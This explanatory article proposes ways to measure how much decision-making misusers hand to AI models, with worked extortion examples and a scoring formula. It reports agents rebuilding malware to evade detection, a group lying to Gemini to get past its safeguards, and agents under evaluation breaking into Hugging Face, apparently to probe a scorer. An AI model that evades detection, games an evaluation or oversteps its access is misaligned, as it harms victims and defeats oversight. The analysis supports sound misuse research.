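# Measuring how much judgment misusers delegate to AI

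## The difference between technical help and delegated judgment

People who commit fraud, break into computer networks or run propaganda campaigns now use general-purpose AI models much as everyone else does, to write software, draft text and get advice about what to do. Most of the AI companies, security firms and academics who study this misuse ask how much more a misuser can do with a model than without one. That is a different question from how much of the decision-making the misuser hands over to the model. A thief may make every choice alone even with a very capable assistant, or may follow a mediocre one's advice on everything.

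An intruder who has got into a company's network might tell an AI model, "Write a script that copies everything in this folder to my server." The intruder might also ask, "Here is a list of the files we took. Which ones matter most?"

In the script request, the operator (the person or group directing the misuse) has already decided what to take and where to send it. The model contributes know-how and labour. The files request involves no programming, but the operator delegates more judgment by making it, because the model's answer determines what happens next if the operator follows it.

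Uplift is how much more harm an operator can do with AI, or how much faster they can do it. Skill uplift is the part that comes from technical knowledge or labour the model supplies while the operator decides what to do. Delegated judgment means the choices the operator leaves to the model about what to do, whom to target, when to act or how far to go.

Those choices differ in importance. Strategic decisions set an operation's aim, target and terms, such as whether to steal or sabotage, which company to attack and how much money to demand. Tactical decisions pick the next move within the operation, such as which machine to try or which documents to read first. Technical decisions determine how to carry out that move. The files request calls for a tactical decision. If the operator then asks what the company would pay to keep those files private, that question is strategic.

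The script request also involves choices. The model picks a programming language, a way of handling errors, and perhaps an order for the copying. Technical decisions like these are part of the work, as they are when anyone hires a programmer, so they count as skill uplift. The distinction is not always clear, though. If the script also deletes the originals after copying them, and the operator never asked for that, the deletion counts as judgment even though it is one line of code, because it changes how far the harm goes.

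### Who does the work and who decides

"The AI did more" can mean that the model did more of the work or that it made more of the decisions. Either the person or the model can do each of these, which gives four combinations.

| | The person decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| **The person does the work** | An intruder reads the stolen files and picks out the contracts to use as leverage. | A fraudster asks what to tell a victim and when, then makes the phone calls as instructed. |
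| **The model does the work** | An operator names a folder and a destination, and the model writes and runs the copying script. | An operator asks for "anything valuable" on a network, and the model looks around, picks the files and copies them. |

There are examples of the lower row in real operations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a Russian espionage group that used AI at every point in its operations. The model ran commands on victims' systems under the group's direction. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents (models set up to carry out many steps using software tools) rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The people stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions behind these workflows.

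No one approved the individual rebuilds, but a person had made the rule that a detected tool should be rebuilt. Standing instructions are rules like this one, which an operator writes in advance and which settle later choices without a new prompt. Because of them, a person's absence at the moment of action is weak evidence that the model decided. In the espionage case, the model made many technical decisions, but they served a policy set by the group.

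The same publication describes looser instructions from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. Operators often gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The model then assessed the environment, wrote and ran scripts, and repeated the cycle until it finished. Often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems at all. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking". It fits the lower right cell well because much of the tactical choice had moved to the model. But across the cyber operations the publication covers, people still mostly chose the victims, and they reviewed the stolen data. A whole operation therefore seldom fits in one cell, and it makes more sense to place each decision separately.

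The upper right cell is the easiest to overlook, because the model has no direct contact with the victim. The best evidence that people behave this way comes from ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* In one cluster, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. The model gave them complete messages with timing instructions, such as waiting three to four hours, and the users appeared to send the messages word for word or nearly so. Some users in the study later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me."

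Sharma and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between skill and judgment. They count outsourcing a value-laden decision as potentially disempowering, but not merely losing a skill. On their account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered than before. The study doesn't fit the table exactly, because the model also did part of the work by writing the messages. These users were also not criminals. The study shows that people will carry out a model's choices, but not how often misusers do so.

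### Four functions that automation can take over separately

Engineers faced a version of this problem in cockpits and air traffic control long before chatbots. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) looked for a principled way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A machine can take over any of the four to a high or low degree, regardless of how much of the other three it handles.

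For choosing and acting, they used a scale of ten levels. At level one the computer offers no help. At level two it lists all the options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At level eight it informs the person only if asked, and at level nine only if it decides to. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

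Several rungs of the ladder have direct counterparts in misuse. An approval point is a moment when the operation waits for a person to say yes or no, and a ratified decision is a choice that the model recommended and a person approved. Ratified decisions sit around level five. They are hard to classify because "the person decided" and "the model decided" are both partly true, but the ladder at least gives them a separate place.

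Sorting three requests by function shows how much a plain "who decided?" would miss.

| Request | Gathering | Analysis | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy this folder to my server | Person | Person | Person | Model |
| Which of these files matter most? | Person | Model | Model suggests, person accepts or not | Person |
| Get me anything valuable | Model | Model | Model | Model |

As an example of the middle row, suppose the operator gives the model a list of ten thousand files and the model ranks three at the top. If the operator opens only those three, the model has formally done the analysis and the operator has made the choice, but the ranking has in effect excluded the other files. Heavy automation of analysis can therefore determine a choice that formally remains with the person. How far it does so depends on whether the operator could have judged the list unaided and whether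 they tried to. Recording analysis and choice separately helps readers see where this may have happened.

Parasuraman and colleagues were writing for designers of systems whose purpose is already fixed, such as keeping aircraft apart in air traffic control. In misuse, an operator might also let a model choose the purpose, so the four functions need to be applied to each decision in turn, including strategic ones. When an extortionist sets a demand, for example, someone has to find the victim's accounts, estimate what the victim can afford, settle on a figure and send the demand. An operator might leave the first two steps to a model but insist on choosing the figure, or might do the research by hand and then ask the model for a figure.

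### What a single autonomy level leaves out

Many writers on AI agents describe a system with one number. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation into a six-level scale for security tools. The scale records whether a system can by itself plan, scan for weaknesses, exploit them, and apply countermeasures.

| Level | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
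| 0: No tools | No | No | No | No |
| 1: Manual tools | No | No | No | No |
| 2: LLM-assisted | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3: Semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4: Cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5: Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scale was meant to counter inflated marketing claims. XBOW, an AI system that hunts for security flaws, had topped a leaderboard on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, and its maker said it needed no human input. But the maker's security team had reviewed the findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system is not at Level 5 if a person can veto it at any point, which is a good rule for testing a vendor's claim of full autonomy.

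The scale is a flawed measure of delegated judgment because its levels always have the machine take over planning first. An operator who writes a complete plan and has a model do the scanning and exploiting fits no row, though this is a larger version of the script request. The four yes-or-no columns allow sixteen combinations, but the six levels use only four.

Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries in the table because they differ in human oversight, which has no column. A system stays below Level 5 whether its supervisor approves everything or rewrites the plan every morning, so the level number doesn't distinguish between these cases.

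The scale's largest omission is strategy. Professional testers attack systems with the owner's permission, and the client tells them what to attack, so a scale for their tools doesn't need a column for choosing the target. The scale also has no column for setting terms, such as a ransom, though it has one for repairs, which a criminal doesn't need. A model that picked the victim, planned and ran the intrusion, and set the ransom would reach Level 3, the same level as a model that attacked one machine its operator named.

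*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up training guide for security staff, maps the levels onto three ways of working, with AI as a tool (Levels 0 to 2), a partner (Levels 2 to 4) or an agent (Levels 4 to 5). In the partner mode, the AI makes suggestions and a person makes the final decisions, while in the agent mode, the AI works independently under oversight. This adds to the ambiguity because Level 4 falls in both modes. Someone told only that an attacker's system was "Level 4" cannot tell whether a person was making the final decisions.

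Other schemes avoid some of this by stating what they rank. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from directing the agent to only observing it, and treats the level as a design decision separate from capability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also separates the two, since systems built on the same model can be at different levels even if they differ only in whether a person approves each action. In misuse cases, then, a stronger model does not by itself mean that its operator has delegated more.

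Some recent frameworks divide authority into separate kinds. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes authority to perform a task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and machines work together, though it then combines the four into five levels. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists autonomy levels and human roles separately, and lets only people set the specification, answer for the result and halt the system. Ghanem is describing legitimate software teams, but extortionists can also keep the power to halt the system, even though they have no auditors.

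The most useful refinement for misuse comes from supply-chain management. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), the person owns the goal at every level of autonomy, and the job of turning it into action moves to the machine. At the higher levels, this job includes interpreting the goal. An operator who says "make this company pay" owns the goal, but if the model chooses whether to threaten to publish data, lock up machines or approach the company's customers, it has made a strategic decision on the operator's behalf. Saying that "humans set the objectives" can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the strategy.

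A single level can still be useful, and the security company Sophos offers one as a triage label for incidents that analysts need to sort fast. Its *A double-edged bleeding edge* describes a "gradient of autonomy" from attacks in which a person drives and AI is a tool in the passenger seat to attacks in which AI drives and the person sets the destination. The metaphor contains two variables, since whoever sets the destination makes a strategic decision and whoever drives makes the tactical and technical ones. Sophos drops the gradient when it discusses a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025. It says instead that the AI decided in real time what to probe next and people supplied the strategic direction, which is more informative than a single level.

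### What uplift measures

Researchers on AI risk usually talk about uplift instead, and the usual definition compares two outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body of AI developers, contrasts what users could achieve in carrying out an attack with a model and without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the comparison into a ratio:

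U = (performance of person with AI) ÷ (performance of person alone)

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means the person did five times as well with the model's help. If the person could do nothing alone, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of an entirely new capability.

Anthropic's September 2026 publication defines uplift more broadly, as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it. It considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast an operation moves, how many victims it reaches and how far it gets into each.

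The term "uplift" is not entirely settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) call the notion "not well defined" and reserve "skills-based" uplift for practical ability at the bench, not knowledge about it. Both count as skill uplift in the wider sense, which also includes labour. Whether a model explains a procedure or guides a novice through it, someone other than the model has chosen the procedure.

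All of these definitions compare results, so they don't show who made the decisions behind those results. Suppose an intruder who used to break into one company a month now breaks into five with a model's help. The ratio U is 5 whether the intruder chose the companies, planned each break-in and had the model write the code, or just told the model to find some companies to rob and left the rest to it.

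Uplift and delegated judgment can also occur without each other. An experienced extortionist who is too lazy to pick victims and lets a model do it, with no better results, has delegated a strategic decision but gained no uplift. A novice who has already chosen a victim and gets working code from a model may have infinite uplift without delegating any judgment.

Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to closing the gap. They want experiments to test the model alone as well, to catch cases where the "person with AI" merely relays the model's output. They then define a second ratio, S, as the joint performance divided by the better of the person's and the model's solo performances. In the example, if the model would have managed five break-ins by itself, S is 1, and the intruder added nothing measurable. If the model gets nowhere without someone to direct it, S is 5. S is useful evidence of what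 the person contributed, but it is still evidence about capability. An operator can overrule a model that would have done well alone, or defer to one that would not have.

Measures of speed, scale and depth also don't show who made the decisions. In one case in Anthropic's account, a ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, spanning over 40 corporate customers of a software provider, in about 34 hours, and "AI agents performed nearly all of the work." This describes the operation's speed and scale and the agents' share of the labour, but not who decided to go through the provider to reach its customers.

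### Harmful acts that nobody delegated

Judgment is delegated only when a person hands it to the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful objective and the system may follow instructions faithfully, from autonomous misalignment, in which the system's behaviour departs from what people intended.

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the roughly 700 agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI had not intended the attack and no misuser had asked for it, so nobody had delegated the decisions behind it to the agents, however many they made.

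The two mechanisms can coexist, in which case the operator's instructions have to determine how an action is classified. Say an extortionist sends an agent to copy a company's data, and the agent also destroys the backups. If the extortionist had told it to do whatever would make the company pay, the destruction counts as delegated judgment, even if it surprised the extortionist. If the instructions said to leave the systems intact, the agent departed from them and made a choice that had not been delegated to it. In a common intermediate case, the operator gave a narrow order and never mentioned backups. The operator may not have cared what happened to them, or may not have considered that the agent might destroy them, and the wording of a single prompt often won't show which.

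## Listing the decisions and scoring who made them

An extortion operation involves dozens of choices, from which company to attack down to the file format of the stolen data. Whether an analyst finds that a model made most of them depends heavily on which choices the analyst lists, how they weight each one, and how they score those that a model proposed and a person approved.

Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues have already made this kind of count for ordinary programming work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), they analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A classifier (here, a model that reads each transcript and answers set questions about it) listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to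 take and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions, and delegated the rest to Claude.

That is close to what a measure for misuse would need, but it has gaps. "Planning" combines choosing an aim with choosing an approach, a difference that matters a great deal in a crime. The study assigns every decision to either the user or Claude, which leaves no place for ratified decisions. It also excludes single-prompt sessions with no conversation, many of them launched by other programs, and an operator with good standing instructions might work mostly that way. A search found no version applied to misuse. The formula below therefore illustrates how such a measure could work, and nobody has calibrated its weights.

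Other published scales give one rating to a whole conversation. Anthropic (2026), in the Economic Index report *Economic primitives*, rates from 1 to 5 how far users delegate decision-making to Claude. The report distinguishes this from automation, since a request to translate a paragraph into French delegates all of the work but very little judgment. Requests for help with software and with everyday life both average about 3.5, but the rating doesn't show which decisions users delegated in either case. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, uses five levels of human agency. Several of its definitions describe how much human input the AI needs, so it is hard to place an extortionist who insists on picking every victim when the model could do it.

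### From an operation to a list

In a hypothetical case, an extortionist uses an AI agent to break into a company, copy its files and demand money for not publishing them.

The analyst first decides where the operation begins and ends. Counting only from the break-in to the copying of the files would leave out the choice of victim and the ransom. A reasonable span runs from the decision to commit this kind of crime to the last contact with the victim.

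The analyst next lists the decisions. A choice belongs on the list if there was a real alternative that would have changed what happened. This includes choices to hold back, such as leaving the staff's medical records alone, and choices the operator made away from the keyboard, which a model's logs won't contain. The analyst should finish the list before scoring anything, because it is easy to keep finding extra decisions for whichever side one already suspects.

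Each decision is then classified as strategic, tactical or technical according to what it affects, however small it looks in the record. A threat to contact the company's customers may be one line in a draft email, but it is strategic because it sets the terms of the extortion.

For each decision, the analyst also records who set the goal it served, who produced the options, who chose among them, and who could veto the choice. Four entries from the invented case might look like this.

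| Decision | Class | Set the goal | Produced the options | Chose | Could veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which company to attack | Strategic | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| How much to demand | Strategic | Person | Model | Model recommended, person approved | Person |
| Which folders to search | Tactical | Person | Model | Model | Person, but the agent did not wait |
| How to compress the files | Technical | Person | Model | Model | Person, but the agent did not wait |

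*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want from AI agents in everyday life and work. Participants judged separately how much work an agent should do, how closely they themselves should stay involved, how much the agent should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. An extortionist can likewise let an agent lead but keep the final decision on the ransom.

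An operator can nearly always stop the agent, so a bare "yes" in the veto column carries little information. The column should record whether the operation had an approval point for that choice. If the agent searched the folders while the extortionist slept, the model made that choice, even though the extortionist could in theory have stopped it.

### The delegation share

With the list complete, the delegation share is a weighted average:

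D = sum(w × a) / sum(w)

Here w is a decision's weight, and a ranges from 0 if the person chose to 1 if the model chose. A score of 1 matches what *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) calls a delegate, an AI agent that a person uses to take an action "without reviewing its choice".

Ratified decisions don't fit a score of either 0 or 1, so the analyst calculates D twice, once with all of them at 0 and once with all of them at 1, and reports the two results as a range. Scoring each at 0.5 to get a single number would be arbitrary, because nothing in a record distinguishes an approval worth 0.5 from one worth 0.3.

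Suppose the list for the extortion case has 20 decisions. The extortionist chose the aim, the victim, and whether to publish if the company refused to pay, and approved the ransom the agent proposed. Among the tactical decisions, the agent chose its own route through the network, while the extortionist approved its choice of documents to use as leverage and its timing for the demand. The agent made almost all the technical decisions.

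| Class | Decisions | Model chose | Ratified | Person chose | Delegation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Tactical | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50–83% |
| Strategic | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0–25% |
| All, equal weights | 20 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 60–75% |
| All, weights 1, 2 and 5 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 5 | about 36–57% |

With equal weights, the model made 12 of the 20 decisions if none of the ratified ones count as its own, and 15 if they all do. The last row gives a technical decision a weight of 1, a tactical one 2 and a strategic one 5, for a total of 10 + 12 + 20 = 42. The model's part is 9 + 6 = 15 without the ratified decisions and 24 with them, because two of them are tactical and one is strategic.

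An analyst could therefore report that the AI made as much as three quarters of this extortionist's decisions, or as little as a third. Weights of 1, 2 and 5 count a strategic choice five times as much as a technical one, which is a judgment, and someone else could defend 1, 3 and 10. Analysts should settle the weights before scoring and publish the equal-weight result alongside the weighted one, so that readers can see how much the weighting changed the result.

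Where the analyst sets the start of the operation matters about as much. If it starts at the break-in, the list loses two choices the extortionist made, the aim and the victim. The conduct is the same, but the equal-weight range rises from 60–75% to 67–83%, and the strategic share from 0–25% to 0–50%.

The range covers only doubt about what the approvals meant. It is not a margin of error, because it doesn't account for decisions that the analyst missed or misclassified.

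Some measures report only the top of the range. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes a survey question on what fraction of a company's recurring decisions are "AI recommended or fully automated". For the extortionist, the answer would be 75%, with the ransom figure grouped with the compression settings.

### Whether an approval was real

It would be a mistake to score every approval of a model's proposal as the person's own choice, because the person may have approved it without much thought, just to move on. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report on how AI companies delegate their own research to AI agents, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. They cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers instructed agents to covertly favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.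 Some of those people would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests.

Ghanem gives software security teams a list of signs that a reviewer is really reviewing. Several also apply to criminals: how long the review took, what information the reviewer had, and how often the reviewer overrode the machine.

Approval time is most informative when it is very short. An operator who approves 30 proposed victims in one minute has not looked into any of them. Quick approval of a single proposal is more ambiguous, because the operator may have had that company in mind for weeks.

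The information available to the operator can settle some of these cases. An extortionist given only a ransom figure had little to judge it by, while one also given the company's revenue and two alternative figures had at least something to weigh. The operator may also know things the model does not. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) has one measure for what a person uniquely contributed to the information behind a past decision and another for how reasonable the person's action was. An extortionist who used to work at the victim company might contribute a good deal of the information behind the choice of documents, even if they approved that choice in a second.

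Counting overrides is informative only when there are many decisions. In Ghanem's view, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing at all. Suppose one in ten of a model's proposals is plainly bad. The chance that 40 proposals in a row contain no bad one is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%, so an operator who approved all 40 almost certainly let some bad ones through. With five proposals the chance is 59%, so approving all five shows very little. The invented case has only three ratified decisions, so counting overrides wouldn't help there.

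Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they override. They compare this to the way the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds. Nobody can run this test on a crime that is already over, but the model's own mistakes can partly substitute for planted flaws. If the agent chose a contract that had expired years earlier as its best leverage, and the extortionist approved it without comment, the extortionist probably didn't give the choice much thought.

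Where the evidence is good enough, the analyst should take the decision out of the ratified group and score it at 0 or 1. If an operator changed the proposed ransom before sending it, the operator made the final choice and the decision scores 0, even though the model supplied the starting figure. The analyst should investigate the most heavily weighted decisions first. For example, evidence that the extortionist had approved the ransom figure blindly would raise the low end of the weighted range from 36% to 48%.

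### Would a different recommendation have changed anything?

Time, information and overrides are indirect evidence of whether the operator would have acted differently if the model had recommended something else. If so, the model in effect made the choice and a is 1; otherwise, a is 0.

A decision is delegated if the operator would have approved a different recommendation just as readily. Suppose an extortionist would have demanded $500,000 unaided, and the model recommends $500,000. The model didn't change the amount, but if the extortionist would have approved $200,000 or $900,000 just as readily, the decision was still delegated. Comparing the decision with what the operator would have done without any model measures uplift instead.

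Scorers can sometimes come close to answering the counterfactual question from the records. If an operator asks the same thing twice, gets different answers, and acts on the latest one each time, that suggests the model made the choice. If an operator keeps rephrasing the question until the model names the company the operator wanted all along, that suggests the operator made it. Often the records contain no such evidence, and the decision should stay in the range.

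Researchers who study automated systems have quantified a related idea, a person's responsibility for outcomes. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the ResQu model, which defines this responsibility as the expected share of the person's unique contribution to the overall outcomes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the model's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility participants actually took on. The study implies that people working with far more capable systems will have little causal responsibility, even in formally important roles. This is a reason to lean towards a score of 1 when a novice approves a plan they had no means of assessing.

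A delegation share nearer to 1 does not make the novice less guilty. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) assigns blame by treating a change to how a system makes decisions as an action in itself, which can be compared with the alternatives. On that approach, a person can be blamed for handing a crime over to an agent. The delegation share describes how an operation worked and is a poor guide to how severely anyone should be punished.

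### Choices that standing instructions settled

An operator who writes good standing instructions may be absent for nearly the whole operation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, compares such instructions to a computer program. The user's "program" is a delegation policy that sets out what the agent may do, when, and how independently. If someone writes a program that deletes every file older than a year, we would say that the person, not the computer, decided which files to delete.

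By the same reasoning, a choice is scored as the person's if the instructions settled it and as the model's if they left it open. To tell which, the analyst can ask whether a different model, given the same instructions and facts, could have chosen differently and still complied. "Attack the largest company on this list" settles the target, while "Attack whichever company on this list looks most likely to pay" leaves that choice almost entirely to the model, even though a person gives both instructions and the model carries out both unattended.

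Many instructions settle one decision but leave others open. The Russian espionage group's rule settled whether to rebuild a detected tool, but not how, so the decision to rebuild scores 0 and the technical decisions in each rebuild score 1.

Companies that use agents legitimately also set limits in advance. Ghanem describes a pre-authorised "action envelope", in which an accountable person defines what a machine may do at speed and within what bounds. Setting these limits does not determine which of the permitted actions the machine will take. If an extortionist allows an agent to demand up to $1 million and the agent asks for $700,000, the list should include both the extortionist's decision on the limit and the model's decision on the amount.

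Two complications come up often. First, the model may have drafted the instructions. If the operator asked for a set of rules, skimmed them and saved the file, the rules are a ratified decision, and so is everything they settle. Second, an agent may act outside its instructions. The students' study suggests that users can regret what an agent did even when its output was correct, because they would not have authorised the action. Nobody delegated the choice to act outside the instructions, so it should go on a separate list and stay out of both sums in the formula.

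### How splitting decisions inflates the count

Decisions have no natural unit, so a copying script could count as one technical choice or as three (language, error handling and order). If a second analyst split each of the model's nine technical decisions in the extortion case into three, the list would grow from 20 decisions to 38, and the model's share under equal weights would rise from 60–75% to 79–87%. Using weights of 1, 2 and 5 does not remove the effect, since the share would still rise from 36–57% to 55–70%.

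Splitting a decision can also lower the AI's share. If the choice of victim were listed as four decisions (country, industry, size and company), all made by the extortionist, the AI's share of strategic decisions would drop from 0–25% to 0–14%.

One partial remedy is to count two choices separately only if someone could sensibly have changed one without changing the other. A more robust one is to fix each class's total weight in advance and divide it among the decisions in that class. If the technical, tactical and strategic classes keep totals of 10, 12 and 20, the second analyst's splitting moves the weighted range only from 36–57% to 37–59%. This doesn't correct for splitting within a class, but it stops a long list of trivial choices from outweighing the strategic ones.

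If an agent applies one rule to 500 companies, the list could have one entry or 500. Counting the rule once, and noting how often it ran, keeps the delegation share from becoming a measure of scale. The same convention has to apply to the model's own choices, so 500 victims it picked in the same way also make one entry.

Counting an agent's actions instead of its decisions is the extreme form of splitting, and Anthropic's coding study shows why it misleads. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 where the user kept control of execution, so action counts do rise with delegation to some extent. But they also rise with the user's expertise. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12, because people who know their subject can direct more work with each instruction. By action count, a skilled criminal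 giving exact orders might appear to have delegated more than a beginner who asks the model what to do next.

### Checking that two people would give the same scores

Scoring involves so many judgment calls that one analyst's result depends on that analyst's habits. The usual safeguard is to have two people (coders) label the decisions independently and see how often they agree. They need a common list of decisions to label, but comparing lists they made separately is useful first, because people may disagree more about what counts as a decision than about who made it.

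Raw agreement can mislead, because two coders who both label most decisions "model" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose coder A labels the 20 decisions as in the earlier table, and coder B labels the same decisions independently.

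| | B: model | B: ratified | B: person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: model** | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| **A: ratified** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **A: person** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |

The coders agree on 11 + 1 + 4 = 16 of the 20 decisions, or 80%. Each coder used "model" for 60% of the decisions, "ratified" for 15% and "person" for 25%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 44.5% of the decisions. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445), or about 0.64, which is a fair amount better than chance but well short of perfect agreement.

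Both coders arrive at an equal-weight share of 60–75% because their totals happen to match, but they disagree about four individual decisions. Matching results are therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable. All four disagreements are about whether a decision was ratified. Of the five decisions that at least one coder called ratified, the two coders agreed on only one. If the analyst treats every disputed decision as uncertain, the range widens to 55–80%.

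Kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree, if one label dominates. Suppose two coders look only at the ten technical decisions, and each credits the person with one, but not the same one. They agree on 80% of the decisions, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is slightly negative. It's best to publish the raw agreement and the table of labels along with kappa.

Models will probably do much of this labeling, since agent sessions can be very long. According to Anthropic's coding study, sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, which is somewhat reassuring, but Ghanem argues that models with shared training data or lineage tend to make the same mistakes, so two of them may agree because they are wrong in the same way. A person should label at least a sample before seeing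 the model's answers. The labels should be simple. For the Anthropic Economic Index report, researchers compared classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and for some measures a simple classifier did better than an elaborate one.

### Why the classes need separate figures

A second extortionist might let the model choose the aim, the victim, the ransom and whether to publish, but personally make half of the tactical and half of the technical decisions. The model makes 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 of the 20 decisions, or 60%. That equals the low end for the first extortionist, who chose the victim personally and only took advice on the ransom. From the total alone, a reader can't tell whether someone used an agent as a skilled employee or asked it to plan a crime and then helped carry it out.

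The figures by class distinguish the two cases, with a strategic share of 100% in one and 0–25% in the other. Because that 25% is one decision out of four, the counts should appear next to the percentages.

An operation with several victims or stages may need a separate delegation share for each. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company's average can hide lines of research in which AI agents lead every task, since people remain involved in most of the other work. Similarly, an extortionist might supervise every step of a break-in but leave the entire negotiation to a model, which a delegation share for the negotiation alone would show.

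## Finding evidence of who decided

The extortionist's 20 decisions were easy to score because the example included all the facts. A real operation leaves only partial records, usually made for other purposes, such as billing customers or detecting intruders. An investigator may know to the second when a file left a network without knowing who decided to take it.

### Provider logs

Provider logs are an AI company's records of prompts, outputs and tool use. They are the best evidence about ratified decisions because they record the conversation in order. An analyst can use them to tell whether an operator asked for a ransom figure or supplied one, how quickly the operator accepted the model's answer, and whether the operator kept asking until the model gave a particular answer.

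The place where the victim's name first appears in the logs helps show who chose the victim. If the name first appears in the model's output, and not in a file the operator provided, the model probably proposed the victim. If it first appears in a prompt, it came from outside the session, and the operator, an accomplice or another AI model could have supplied it. Logs are therefore better evidence that a model made a choice than that a person did.

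Misusers also lie in their prompts. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a quarterly series from the company's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a hacking group that Google calls UNC2814. To get around the safeguards of Google's model Gemini, the group told it to act as an expert in router security and help with an audit. An analyst who believed this story would record the operation's aim as a security audit.

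An account's log can also give the wrong impression of who made a decision. The same edition describes middlemen who resell anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that open one account after another. An operator might use one account to ask which companies are most likely to pay, then use another to order an attack on the top one. In the second account's log, the operator would appear to have chosen the victim, although a model had picked it an hour earlier. Anthropic's September cases include a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. In such a case, the log may identify an innocent customer as the user.

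The company holds the logs, and outsiders normally see only the excerpts and summaries it publishes.

### Files from the operator's own machines

Criminals are often careless with their servers. CloudSEK, a security company, investigated an operation that stole cryptocurrency wallet keys, starting from a server whose owner had left the whole home folder open to anyone. The server held well over a hundred thousand files, including transcripts of AI-agent sessions, configuration files and a separate folder for each target. Saved transcripts like these can give an outside analyst much of the information that an AI company gets from its own logs, and they may cover several companies' models.

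Instruction files are especially valuable because an analyst can read the standing instructions and see which decisions they left to the AI. The news site CyberInsider describes another exposed server, which ran a reconnaissance platform called "Recon" and held files named AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md and a folder for the agents' memory. Developers conventionally use AGENTS.md to tell agents how to behave. A memory folder may contain the agents' notes, which might show why they chose one approach over another.

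These files rarely establish who wrote the instructions. A model may have drafted them, or they may have come with the software. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that several groups now attack victims with open-source frameworks built for legitimate security testing. The developer of such a tool chose its default settings. They score 0 because the model didn't choose them, but it would be wrong to say the operator thought about them.

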